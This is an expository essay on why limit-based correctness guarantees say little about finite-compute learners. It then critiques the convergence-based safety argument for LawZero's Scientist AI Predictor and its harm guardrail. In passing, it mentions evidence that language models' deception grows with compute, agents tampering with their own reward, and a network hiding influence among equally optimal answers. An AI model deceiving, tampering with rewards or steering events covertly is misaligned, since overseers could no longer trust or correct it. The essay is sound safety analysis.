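# When asymptotic correctness guarantees say little about finite-compute learned systems

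## What a guarantee in the limit promises and what it leaves open

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a method's error goes to zero as some resource, such as data, running time or training steps, grows without bound. Much of statistics and machine learning rests on such proofs. They exist for Markov chain samplers, which explore a probability distribution by a long random walk, and for several ways of training neural networks to reproduce a distribution. A non-asymptotic bound instead limits the error after a stated, finite amount of data or computation. Every real system stops after a finite amount of both, so anyone relying on an asymptotic guarantee also needs to know how close to the limit the system has come. AI safety researchers now use asymptotic guarantees too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has a main theorem meant to cover every training step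 and, as a fallback, an asymptotic guarantee that derives a system's safety from its convergence to the correct probabilities.

### Probabilities and the distances between them

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and an observer gives each possibility probability 1/2 before the first toss. These probabilities are the prior. The first two tosses then come up heads, which has probability 1/4 with the fair coin and 9/16 with the weighted one. Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's prior probability by its probability of producing two heads, then rescales the results to add up to one. The new probabilities, called the posterior, are 4/13 (about 0.31) for the fair coin and 9/13 (about 0.69) for the weighted one. Averaging the two coins' chances of heads with the posterior weights gives a probability of 35/52 (about 0.673) that the third toss lands heads.

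If the coin is the weighted one, the right forecast was 0.75. The total variation distance between the two forecasts, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event, is 0.077. Log loss scores a forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. For the 0.673 forecast, the loss is 0.396 nats if the toss is heads and 1.118 if it is tails, which averages 0.576 under the true coin. Someone who knew the coin would still lose 0.562 on average, the entropy of the toss, because the outcome is random. The difference of 0.014 nats is the KL divergence from the truth to the forecast.

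The order of the two distributions matters for KL divergence. Suppose a coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000 and a forecaster declares heads certain. The total variation distance is only 0.001, and the KL divergence from forecast to truth is also about 0.001 nats. The KL divergence from truth to forecast is infinite, because the forecaster gave tails probability zero and its true probability is positive. A small total variation distance therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. The converse does hold, because twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the KL divergence. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses an equivalent form of this inequality.

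### More data, more steps, or an exact minimum

People often run together three claims that a method is "correct in the limit". Consistency concerns data. If $P$ is the process that generates the observations and $\hat\theta_n$ is the estimate after $n$ of them, a common form is

$$\forall P\;\;\forall \varepsilon>0\;\;\exists N\;\;\forall n\ge N:\quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{error}(\hat\theta_n)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

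Convergence of a computation concerns steps. The data $D$ stay fixed, $\pi_D$ is the posterior for those data, and $q_t$ is what the algorithm has produced after $t$ steps:

$$\forall D\;\;\forall \varepsilon>0\;\;\exists T\;\;\forall t\ge T:\quad \mathrm{TV}(q_t,\pi_D)\le\varepsilon .$$

For a Markov chain, the smallest such $T$ is the mixing time. The guarantee here covers only convergence to the posterior. With data from two coin tosses, the computation converges to 0.673 rather than 0.75, however long it runs.

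A unique-optimum result has neither a sample size nor a clock in it. It identifies the minimum of a training loss $L$ with the right answer $\pi$:

$$L(q)=\min_{q'}L(q')\iff q=\pi .$$

Whether training reaches that minimum is a separate question, and so is how wrong $q$ can be when its loss is slightly above it. The second question is easy to answer for log loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor trained on sequences from many possible processes, each drawn with its prior probability. The average log loss of any predictor equals the entropy of the data plus the predictor's KL divergence from the Bayesian mixture, which averages the candidate processes' predictions by their posterior weights. So the mixture is the unique minimizer, and a predictor's excess loss is exactly its KL divergence from the mixture. For other losses, relating excess loss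 to distance from the minimizer takes a separate argument.

The first two claims both have the form "for every tolerance there is a time". A non-asymptotic bound starts with a known function $b$ and guarantees that the error is at most $b(n)$ for all $P$ and all $n$. The key difference is that $N$ in the first formula may depend on $P$, which the user does not know.

Quoting a rate of convergence need not fix this. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, study learners that choose a classification rule from labelled examples, assuming that the class of available rules contains rules with error as close to zero as one likes. A class is universally learnable at rate $R$ if

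$$\exists\,\text{learner}\;\;\forall P\;\;\exists\, C,c>0\;\;\forall n:\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{error}_n]\le C\,R(cn).$$

This holds at every $n$, as a finite-time bound would, but $C$ and $c$ are chosen after $P$ and can depend on it. Classical PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory requires one pair of constants to work for every data source. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about regression, where the constants for universal learning "may, and must, depend on the distribution".

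Even with exponential decay, the best rate available, the constants can make a guarantee uninformative until there are millions of examples. For a finite class of rules, Bousquet and colleagues bound the chance that some wrong rule fits all $n$ examples by the number of rules times $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest nonzero error rate among the rules. With 1,000 rules and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound drops below one, and so becomes informative, after about 6,900 examples. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, it takes about 6.9 million.

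For some classes, no rate of convergence can be guaranteed. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the optimal universal rate for any nontrivial class is exponential, proportional to $1/n$, or arbitrarily slow. The class of all measurable rules is in the third group. It has a consistent learner under mild conditions, but for every learner and every rate, however slow, some data source makes the error at least that large at infinitely many sample sizes. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) studies the standard method of picking whichever rule best fits the training data and finds four possible rates, one of which is also arbitrarily slow.

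Uniform finite-time bounds have limitations too. The PAC framework lets the worst-case data source change with the sample size, whereas a practitioner usually has one source and collects more data from it. Measured learning curves can fall much faster than PAC bounds. Bousquet and colleagues show that some problems are universally learnable at an exponential rate but not PAC learnable at all. In those cases, the limit result describes what a practitioner will eventually see better than the worst-case bound does, but it doesn't specify how much data that will take.

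### A consistent estimator that ignores its first 10^100 observations

Consider estimating the mean of a population with finite variance by the following rule:

$$\hat\theta_n=\begin{cases}0 & n\le 10^{100}\\ \text{the sample mean} & n>10^{100}.\end{cases}$$

The rule is consistent. For any tolerance, the error stays within it once $n$ has passed $10^{100}$ and is also large enough for the ordinary sample mean to meet that tolerance. At a billion observations a second, collecting $10^{100}$ observations would take $10^{91}$ seconds, while the universe is roughly $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old. The rule also has the textbook $1/n$ rate. If the true mean is $m$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$, its mean squared error is at most $C/n$ for every $n$, where $C$ is the larger of $\sigma^2$ and $10^{100}m^2$.

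Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, uses a milder version, an estimator that returns 42 for samples smaller than $10^{10}$ and the maximum likelihood estimate otherwise. It is equivalent to maximum likelihood by the usual asymptotic criteria. Geyer quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who wrote that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

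Geyer says every statistician already knows this. The mistake is to check the conditions of a limit theorem and treat that as evidence about the sample in hand. Geyer equally rejects the opposite mistake of dismissing asymptotics as bunk. The 42 rule is a toy that nobody uses, and estimators that people do use often behave as their limit theory predicts at ordinary sample sizes. Geyer's explanation doesn't depend on a growing sample. Maximum likelihood estimates are close to normally distributed when the log likelihood is close to quadratic, which one can check on the actual model and data.

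The other check is simulation. A statistician fits the model, generates new data sets from the fit, and compares the asymptotic formula's results with the known right answer. In Geyer's example from genetics, the formula was slightly off with 500 related individuals, and a confidence interval for heritability needed a correction for bias. With 2,000 individuals the bias was gone and simulation could not improve on the formula. The strongest case for limit results seems to be that they help statisticians find good methods with little effort, while the guarantee comes from a separate finite test of whether those methods work.

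### A finite bound that does not cover any particular round

A bound with explicit constants can also leave a user with little. The best-known example comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of universal prediction. The predictor, $M$, forecasts a sequence of bits by averaging over every computable process, with weight about $2^{-K}$ for a process whose shortest program is $K$ bits long. If the true process is $\mu$, then Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives the bound as

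$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+O(1),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before round $t$ and the last term is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. The reasoning is short. Because $\mu$ is in the average, $M$ gives every string at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between them therefore never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$, which caps the total KL divergence over all rounds. For a single bit the squared error is at most half the KL divergence, and the result follows.

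For a process with a million-bit description, the cap is about 350,000. Whether that is low enough depends on the use. Over a trillion rounds, it keeps the average squared error below four parts in ten million, and it stays the same however long the sequence runs, even though the predictor starts with no knowledge of the process. But it also allows nearly 1.4 million rounds in which the forecast is off by 0.5. Hutter's general result on such sums limits the expected number of rounds with an error above $\varepsilon$ to the cap divided by $\varepsilon^2$, so errors above 0.1 could occur in about 35 million rounds.

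We can't tell from the formula which rounds those are. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state that the predictor's universality "precludes useful statements about the prediction quality at particular time instances", whereas simple independent data typically give an accuracy of order $n^{-1/2}$ at sample size $n$. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, infers from the finite total that errors on individual bits must fall faster than $1/n$. That would follow if the errors shrank steadily, but a finite sum does not require them to. For example, if the squared error is $1/k^2$ at round $2^k$ for each $k \geq 1$ and zero at every other round, the total is about 1.64, but the squared error at round 1,024 is 0.01, about ten times larger than $1/n$.

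Solomonoff saw that late errors could come from a change of subject. If a system answers questions about algebra until its errors are small, and the questions then switch to linguistics, nobody should expect the errors to stay small. In the theory, the process that covers both subjects has a longer description than the one that covers algebra alone, so the cap on total error was higher from the start. The user does not normally know the description length $K$, and so learns this only when the subject changes.

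Chernov and colleagues supply part of what is missing by bounding the errors still to come after $l$ observations. Up to a constant, their bound is $\ln 2$ times the sum of the description length of $\mu$ given the data so far and the description length of the number $l$. In one of their examples, the sequence repeats a single random image of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound is in the millions, while the new one is a small constant once the first image has appeared. The new bound improves understanding, but it is harder to use as a certificate because no algorithm computes these description lengths, or $M$ itself.

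### Five sources of error in a learned predictor

So far the predictor has been an exact Bayesian one. A trained network only approximates such a predictor, and its error has more parts. For a given query, let $p$ be the true distribution of the answer and $\pi$ the exact posterior forecast. Let $f$ be the best approximation to $\pi$ that the model family can express for this query alone, and $a$ the output of the best single network for all queries together. Let $e$ be the output of the network with the lowest loss on the finite training sample, and $q$ the output of the network that training actually delivered. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so

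$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le \underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(p,\pi)}_{\text{posterior}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(\pi,f)}_{\text{family}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(f,a)}_{\text{sharing}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(a,e)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(e,q)}_{\text{optimization}} .$$

Different resources shrink different error terms. More observations about the world shrink the posterior term if one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Hutter shows that if the nearest hypothesis is off by a total KL divergence of $c$ over the whole sequence, $c$ is added to the error bound. If that hypothesis is off by a fixed amount every round, $c$ grows without limit. More training examples shrink the sampling term, and more steps shrink the optimization term if the optimizer converges to the best network. Shrinking the family term or the amortization gap, which is the error from sharing one network, requires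 a different or larger model. A consistency theorem for the posterior therefore applies to only one of the five terms.

The triangle inequality gives only an upper limit, since errors can cancel, but the average squared error splits exactly into the exact posterior's own error and the squared distance between network and posterior. In the earlier example of two heads in a row, a network might forecast heads with probability 0.60 where the posterior gives 0.673. Averaged over the two possible coins with their posterior weights, the network's squared error is then 0.01865, the sum of the posterior's own error (0.01331) and the squared distance (0.00534). Li and Teng prove this identity for whole sequences, for both squared error and KL divergence. They also bound the average excess from finite training by the sum of a representation error (family and sharing together), an optimization error,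 and a sampling term that falls exponentially with the number of training sequences. The constants in the sampling term depend on the training distribution, as they do in universal rates. The expected KL divergence can also be infinite at every finite sample size, because the network may give probability zero to something absent from its training data.

An average also doesn't show which environments the error falls in. If a network's KL divergence from the mixture is just 0.01 bits, its total excess squared error, averaged over the prior, is at most 0.007. Li and Teng show how the same 0.01 bits can ruin the forecasts in one environment. They take an opening sequence that has probability one in a million under the mixture but is certain in some rare environment, and replace the next 10,000 forecasts after it with 50/50 forecasts. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the divergence, because the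 sequence is so unlikely under the mixture. In the rare environment, it adds a squared error of 1/2 in each of the 10,000 rounds.

One remedy is to train on the rare cases deliberately. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from an important family of tasks, the approximation term in Li and Teng's guarantee for that family is of order $\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. Here $\eta$ is the network's remaining KL divergence from the new mixture. The developer has to know which family to add, and the theorem assumes that $\eta$ is small after training on the new mixture.

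## The argument that a predictor converging to a Bayesian posterior is safe

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, works on a design called Scientist AI, which would make predictions without having goals of its own. Its scientific director, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has developed the safety argument over several years. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), he proposed that a neural network should learn to approximate a Bayesian posterior over explanations of the world and block any action that a plausible explanation predicts to be harmful. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) then derived risk bounds for a system that has the exact posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described how a network with finite compute might approximate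 such a posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026) gives the most formal version of the argument.

### What the system would do

Scientist AI works with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Before training, a step called contextualization records measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts. It records nearly everything else as communication acts, noting only that a named source made a claim at a certain time. If a website carries the claim that the Earth is flat, the data show only that the claim appeared there. The claim itself remains a separate hypothesis, and its probability depends on how well it explains all the other records.

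The training target is a posterior $P_n$, obtained by updating a prior over causal models of the world on $n$ such records. The prior favours models with short descriptions. A network called the Predictor takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and outputs a probability $Q(y\mid x)$, which should approximate $P_n(y\mid x)$. A second network, the Explainer, proposes further statements that might explain the query, and the Predictor can average over them. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations, which is meant to keep the Predictor from learning only what people tend to write.

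Bengio's team calls the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the model class and the data, and not on any preference about the answers' effects. An honest answer can still be wrong. Training must also exclude any signal about the consequences of deploying an answer, so that nothing rewards the Predictor for steering events.

A guardrail then decides which answers to release. The designers specify a harm $H$, and the guardrail uses the Predictor itself to estimate how much releasing an answer $q$ in context $c$ would raise the log-odds of that harm, compared with withholding the answer:

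$$\Delta_Q=\Big[\operatorname{logit}Q\big(H\mid c,\text{release }q\big)-\operatorname{logit}Q\big(H\mid c,\text{withhold}\big)\Big]_+ ,\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The plus sign means that a fall in risk counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if $\Delta_Q\ge\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a threshold the designers choose. For scale, raising the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds about 4.6 to the log-odds.

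### Four premises and a limit

The risk of a whole deployment, $a_H(Q)$, is the rise in the log-odds of harm from deploying $Q$ behind its guardrail, compared with withholding every answer. The exact posterior $P_n$ supplies the probabilities in this calculation, whichever Predictor is running. With that definition, the argument from convergence to safety has four premises:

1. The training loss reaches its minimum only at $P_n$ (Requirement 3.34 of the July 2026 paper).
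2. The Predictor $Q_t$ at training step $t$ converges to $P_n$ on the queries that arise in deployment (Assumption 4.13).
3. The error left when training stops fits inside conservative margins (Claim 4.18).
4. A guardrail running on the exact posterior is adequate, meaning that $a_H(P_n)\le A_{\text{safe}}$ for some acceptable level of risk $A_{\text{safe}}$.

Conclusion (the limit result in Appendix A):

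$$\lim_{t\to\infty}a_H(Q_t)=a_H(P_n)\le A_{\text{safe}} .$$

The margins are necessary only for extending the argument from the limit to a system that someone has stopped training and wants to use.

None of the four premises is a theorem. The unique minimum is a specification that the developer's loss has to meet, and losses of this kind do exist, for example those of GFlowNets, a family of methods for training a network to sample from a given distribution. Convergence is an assumption, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states as follows. If $\lambda$ is the distribution of deployment queries, then there is a sequence of tolerances $\delta_t\to0$ such that

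$$\lambda\big\{(x,y):|Q_t(y\mid x)-P_n(y\mid x)|>\delta_t\big\}\to 0 .$$

The paper proves in Proposition 4.14 that confident mistakes become rare, but the proof is a single step from this assumption. If a confident mistake is an answer above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, the two differ by more than 0.05. Once $\delta_t$ has dropped below 0.05, the assumption implies that the share of such queries goes to zero. The same reasoning works for any level of confidence.

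Besides a unique minimum, Requirement 3.34 includes the condition that any sequence of Predictors whose loss approaches the minimum must converge to $P_n$ on each query. Because there are only countably many queries and $\lambda$ is fixed, convergence on each query implies the convergence in Assumption 4.13. It remains to show that training drives the loss to its minimum. A unique minimum does not guarantee this, since an optimizer could stall at a small positive loss forever. The paper's proof of Proposition 4.16, about statements that follow deductively from the data, goes straight from the unique minimum to convergence "with enough computation", without showing that training drives the loss to its minimum or citing Assumption 4.13.

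The claim about margins follows by easy algebra once the size of the error is known. If $Q$ is within $\delta$ of $P_n$, and $Q$ is at least $\delta$ inside some interval, then $P_n$ is in the interval too. But Assumption 4.13 is only that suitable tolerances exist, with no formula for $\delta_t$ in terms of training steps, model size or anything else a developer can observe.

Bengio's team acknowledges most of this, including the lack of a finite-time accuracy bound. The paper's scope section excludes finite-sample and finite-compute corrections to the accuracy claims. To the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable, the team replies that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory, and that margins and abstention should handle what remains. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, likewise describes a formal case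 that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The skipped step in Proposition 4.16 is instead a small mistake in a proof.

Guardrail adequacy is a strong premise too. The guardrail checks one release at a time, whereas $A_{\text{safe}}$ limits the whole deployment. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers, each can pass the check while raising the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01. If these effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which takes a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests a risk budget shared across releases, but it leaves it to a concrete design to establish how single releases relate to the total.

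A simulation in the 2024 oracle paper by Bengio and colleagues shows the same thing. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and any choice may set off an explosion that ends the episode. One guardrail uses the true probability of an explosion, which would not be available in practice. Even so, episodes often ended in an explosion when this guardrail allowed any action with a risk of up to 0.1. If every action carried a risk of exactly 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 93%.

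### Converging predictions and a threshold

The limit result also requires the guardrail's decisions to converge. Convergence of the predictions doesn't guarantee this, because a threshold rule is discontinuous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* nevertheless treats the convergence of the decisions as following "by construction" from that of the predictions.

If the exact rise in log-odds for an answer equals $\alpha$, the exact guardrail withholds it. A Predictor whose estimate at step $t$ is $\alpha-1/t$ releases it at every step, even though the estimate converges to the right value. If a hundred harmful answers are exactly at the threshold and their effects add up, every trained system has a risk of about $100\alpha$, while the exact system has none. The paper mentions an exception for such "knife-edge" cases when it discusses whether a posterior probability is below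 some number, but the limit result omits it.

This gap is fairly easy to repair. There are countably many combinations of query and context, so a developer who picks $\alpha$ at random from an interval will avoid every exact tie with probability one. Each decision will then eventually be right, although it can take arbitrarily long when the answer is very close to the threshold. A developer can also lower the threshold by a margin $m$. As long as the error in the estimated rise is below $m$, every answer the system releases would also pass the exact guardrail. The system will also withhold some answers that the exact guardrail would have released, so this repair relies on withholding being the safe default, which the paper assumes here.

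The log-odds are probably a bigger practical problem than exact ties. Assumption 4.13 concerns differences in probability, and for rare harms a tiny difference in probability can be a huge difference in log-odds. Suppose the exact posterior gives harm a probability of one in a million if the system withholds an answer and one in 10,000 if it releases the answer. A Predictor that assigns one in a million to both cases is off by less than 0.0001, but its estimated rise in log-odds is zero, so the guardrail releases the answer. The asymptotic result still holds, because the error in log-odds also goes to zero eventually. To keep the log-odds finite, the paper treats every probability below some floor as equal to the floor. With a floor of one in a million, probabilities must be accurate to about five in 100 million to guarantee an error below 0.1 in the estimated rise. The guardrail also cannot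 detect any rise in risk that stays below the floor.

Another jump can occur when a forecast influences the event it predicts. A public forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure, so the design requires a forecast that remains correct after its release. If there are several, it may choose the safest. Suppose the exact posterior allows two such forecasts, failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the slightest overestimate of the depositors' reaction eliminates the lower one. A Predictor that always overestimates the reaction, by an amount that shrinks to zero as training continues, will produce only 0.9 at every stage of training. Accepting forecasts that remain nearly correct after release would fix this.

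The guardrail's queries, about the probability of harm after a release, must also converge. The paper requires training to give these queries a minimum weight, but Assumption 4.13 covers only the queries that deployment produces and doesn't specifically mention the guardrail's.

### What a limit result rules out

A limit result can still rule out training methods that would fail even with unlimited compute. If raters approve of an accurate but unwelcome answer 80% of the time and a pleasant falsehood 90% of the time, a system trained to maximize approval becomes less honest as optimization improves, and at the optimum it gives the falsehood. Imitation has a different problem, since a network that predicts human text perfectly also reproduces people's written mistakes. If the loss has its only minimum at the posterior, neither the pleasant falsehood nor the copied mistake can be optimal unless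 the posterior agrees with it.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) rest much of their case on this contrast. They cite evidence that deceptive behaviour in language models increases with compute. They also argue that some failures, such as an agent tampering with its own reward, may appear only once a system has enough compute to discover them. A safety argument for systems much more capable than today's must remain valid as compute grows, so the location of the optimum matters a great deal. The Predictor can also be trained on as many synthetic examples as its developers can generate from the world model. Its error relative to the posterior then depends on compute alone, although real data still limit how accurate the posterior is.

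Uniqueness matters because, if several answers minimized the loss, a hidden process in the network could select among them to influence events without increasing the loss. The answer that minimizes the loss is unique except when the context of a query has probability zero. The conditional probability is then undefined and any answer minimizes the loss, so the 2025 paper calls for excluding inconsistent questions.

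However, the same paper's claim that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers" is stronger than the limit result. Convergence allows the error to grow for a long time before it shrinks, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the error rate need not fall steadily. A limit also doesn't establish which of two methods is more accurate with the same amount of compute. A method with a flawed optimum could be more accurate than one with a correct optimum at every feasible amount of compute.

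Bengio has acknowledged the main obstacle, missing modes, from the start. These are plausible hypotheses to which the network gives very little probability. The 2024 essay called them the "really serious danger" because sampling from the network will not reveal them. The 2025 paper compares training to searching for mountains with only an altimeter, and concedes that only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all. Both propose giving the system every theory that humans have written down, so that it would miss only hypotheses that humans have missed too. The 2026 paper's main theorem addresses other doubts about convergence by bounding the chance of a dangerous Predictor at every training step.

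### From the posterior's estimate of harm to actual harm

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is about $a_H$, which uses the posterior's own probability of harm. If the posterior gives a real danger almost no probability, a deployment can satisfy $a_H\le A_{\text{safe}}$ and still cause the harm. The 2026 paper states that its guarantee is relative to the posterior and treats the posterior's ability to identify hazards as a separate question, which the 2024 oracle paper addresses.

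Bengio and colleagues there consider a countable set of theories, one of which, $\tau^*$, generates the data and has positive prior probability. In the simpler case the observations are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one distribution, and no two theories describe the same distribution. For a proposed action in context $x$, the guardrail looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. Writing $Z_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ observations, it picks

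$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;P(\tau\mid Z_{1:t})\,P(H\mid x,\tau,Z_{1:t}).$$

From some number of observations onwards, $\tilde\tau$ predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a higher product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does.

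Before that point the bound can fail. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.1 and assigns a risk of 0.5, while a rival has a posterior of 0.9 and assigns a risk of 0.1. The products of posterior and risk are 0.05 and 0.09, so the guardrail selects the rival and reports a risk of 0.1. If further data raise the true theory's posterior to 0.6, its product is 0.30 against the rival's 0.04, and the guardrail reports 0.5. The user cannot tell when this switch has happened, so the guarantee is asymptotic. Each observation raises the logarithm of the posterior ratio between the true theory and a rival by, on average, the KL divergence between them. If that divergence is 0.01 nats and the rival starts with a million times the prior probability, the true theory needs roughly 1,400 observations to match the rival's posterior probability.

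Real observations are seldom independent, and an agent's choices affect what it observes next. For this case the paper has a bound that holds at every time. If the data come from the true theory, then the reciprocal of that theory's posterior probability does not rise on average, and such a quantity rarely climbs far above its starting value. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\tau^*\mid Z_{1:t})\ge\delta\,P(\tau^*)\quad\text{for all }t.$$

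The guardrail can therefore rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\kappa<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step, the true theory is in this set and the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts for an action is an upper bound on that action's true risk.

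This bound is non-asymptotic, so exact Bayesian inference gives guarantees for finite data as well as in the limit. However, $\kappa$ depends on the prior probability of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. The simulation with exploding options has 1,024 possible theories with equal prior probability, so a 95% guarantee requires $\kappa$ below about 0.00005. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$, the same guarantee requires $\kappa$ below about $5\times10^{-303}$. A $\kappa$ that small admits so many theories that at least one will probably predict disaster from almost any action.

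In the simulation, with $\kappa$ near zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so agents rarely died and earned little. With $\kappa$ near one, it rarely rejected anything, and agents died often. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages the predicted risk over all theories. When $\kappa$ was large, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk at large $\kappa$.

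The 2026 design averages over theories instead of searching for a pessimistic one. The 2024 result still implies a bound for it, because the average includes the true theory's own contribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(H\mid\tau^*)\le\frac{P_n(H)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)} .$$

If the true theory has a prior probability of $2^{-20}$ and $\delta$ is 5%, the bound excludes nothing unless the posterior's estimate of harm is below about one in 21 million. That is a worst case, but when the data single out the true theory, the posterior's estimate approaches the true risk.

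Some theories can't be distinguished by any amount of data. The oracle paper compares a theory in which $H$ means that harm occurred with one in which $H$ means that the recording system registered harm. While the recording system works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities stay at their prior values. In the 2024 essay, Bengio makes a similar point about causal models, which can fit even infinite observational data equally well but disagree about the effects of an intervention. If the true model has 10% of the posterior and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while an indistinguishable rival has the other 90% and predicts harm with probability 0, the average prediction stays at 0.05 however much data arrive. A guardrail that uses the highest prediction among plausible theories would give 0.5, but it would also raise more false alarms elsewhere.

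### When exact Bayesian inference does not find the truth

All these bounds need realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those under consideration, and they need the true theory to have positive prior probability. The proof for i.i.d. data relies on a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. If nature draws the true theory at random from the prior, then under mild conditions the posterior converges to it with probability one. The theories for which convergence fails therefore have a total prior probability of zero. If there are countably many theories, the posterior converges to the true theory whenever that theory has positive prior probability, since it then cannot belong to a set with probability zero. With a continuum of theories, each one typically has prior probability zero, so the true theory may be one of the exceptions.

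David Freedman showed in the 1960s that such exceptions can occur even when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. In a small example of the same kind, each observation is a run of tosses of a fair coin that ends at the first head. The prior gives half its weight to the wrong theory that the coin lands heads one time in four, and half to theories $T_1,T_2,\dots$, where $T_k$ matches the fair coin except that it gives no probability to runs longer than $k$ tosses. The total variation distance between $T_k$ and the truth is only $2^{-k}$, so the prior includes theories arbitrarily close to the truth. But the weight of $T_k$ is proportional to $e^{-4^k}$. After 1,000 runs, the longest is usually at least 10 tosses, which refutes every $T_k$ with $k$ below 10. The likelihood of the data is about $e^{288}$ times higher under the surviving theories than under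 the wrong one, but their prior weight is only about $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. This imbalance grows with more data, and the posterior converges to the wrong theory.

In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman gave an example closer to ordinary statistics. Each observation is an unknown constant plus symmetric noise, and the prior covers both the constant and the shape of the noise. For some true shapes, the posterior for the constant keeps swinging between two wrong values.

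The usual reply is that these failures need an unfortunate prior, and that known conditions exclude them. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that, for i.i.d. data, a prior avoids them if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, it gives positive probability to the set of theories within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The coin example violates this condition, because each $T_k$ gives long runs probability zero and so has infinite divergence from the truth. A prior based on description length would also have avoided the problem. Specifying $k$ takes few bits, so the weights would fall slowly, and the posterior would converge to the fair coin.

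If the class contains nothing close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. The oracle paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the example of a fair coin when the only theories with positive prior probability are two opposite biases. Say one theory gives heads a probability of 3/4 and the other 1/4. Each toss multiplies or divides the ratio of their posterior probabilities by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is around $3^{100}$. The posterior then puts nearly all its probability on one wrong theory, and as the tosses continue, it will switch to the other and back infinitely often.

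Bayesian prediction does have a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the data are generated. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any theory in the class by at most the logarithm of one over the theory's prior probability. In the example, that is 0.69 nats over the whole sequence. But either biased coin loses 0.837 nats per toss on average, against 0.693 for the fair coin, so a mixture that only matches the better biased coin still predicts poorly.

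More often, a posterior over a wrong class does settle. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the standard result that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. That member may be badly wrong about harm if harm contributes little to the divergence. The posterior's uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. For example, if an analyst estimates a mean with a flat prior and assumes the noise has variance 1 when it is really 4, the posterior's 95% interval will contain the true mean only about 67% of the time, whether there are a hundred observations or a million.

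Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a worse failure in simple linear regression. Their models assumed the same amount of noise at every data point, but the noise in the data varied. As the sample grew, posterior weight shifted to increasingly complex models. Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power, called the learning rate, which is chosen from the data. In the example of the mean, a learning rate of 1/4 restores the correct 95%. Jewson covers several ways of choosing the rate and notes that a single rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. Other remedies replace log loss with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers. A developer could train a predictor towards one of these modified posteriors, and the convergence argument would apply to the new target, but someone would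 have to choose the modification for harms on which there is little data.

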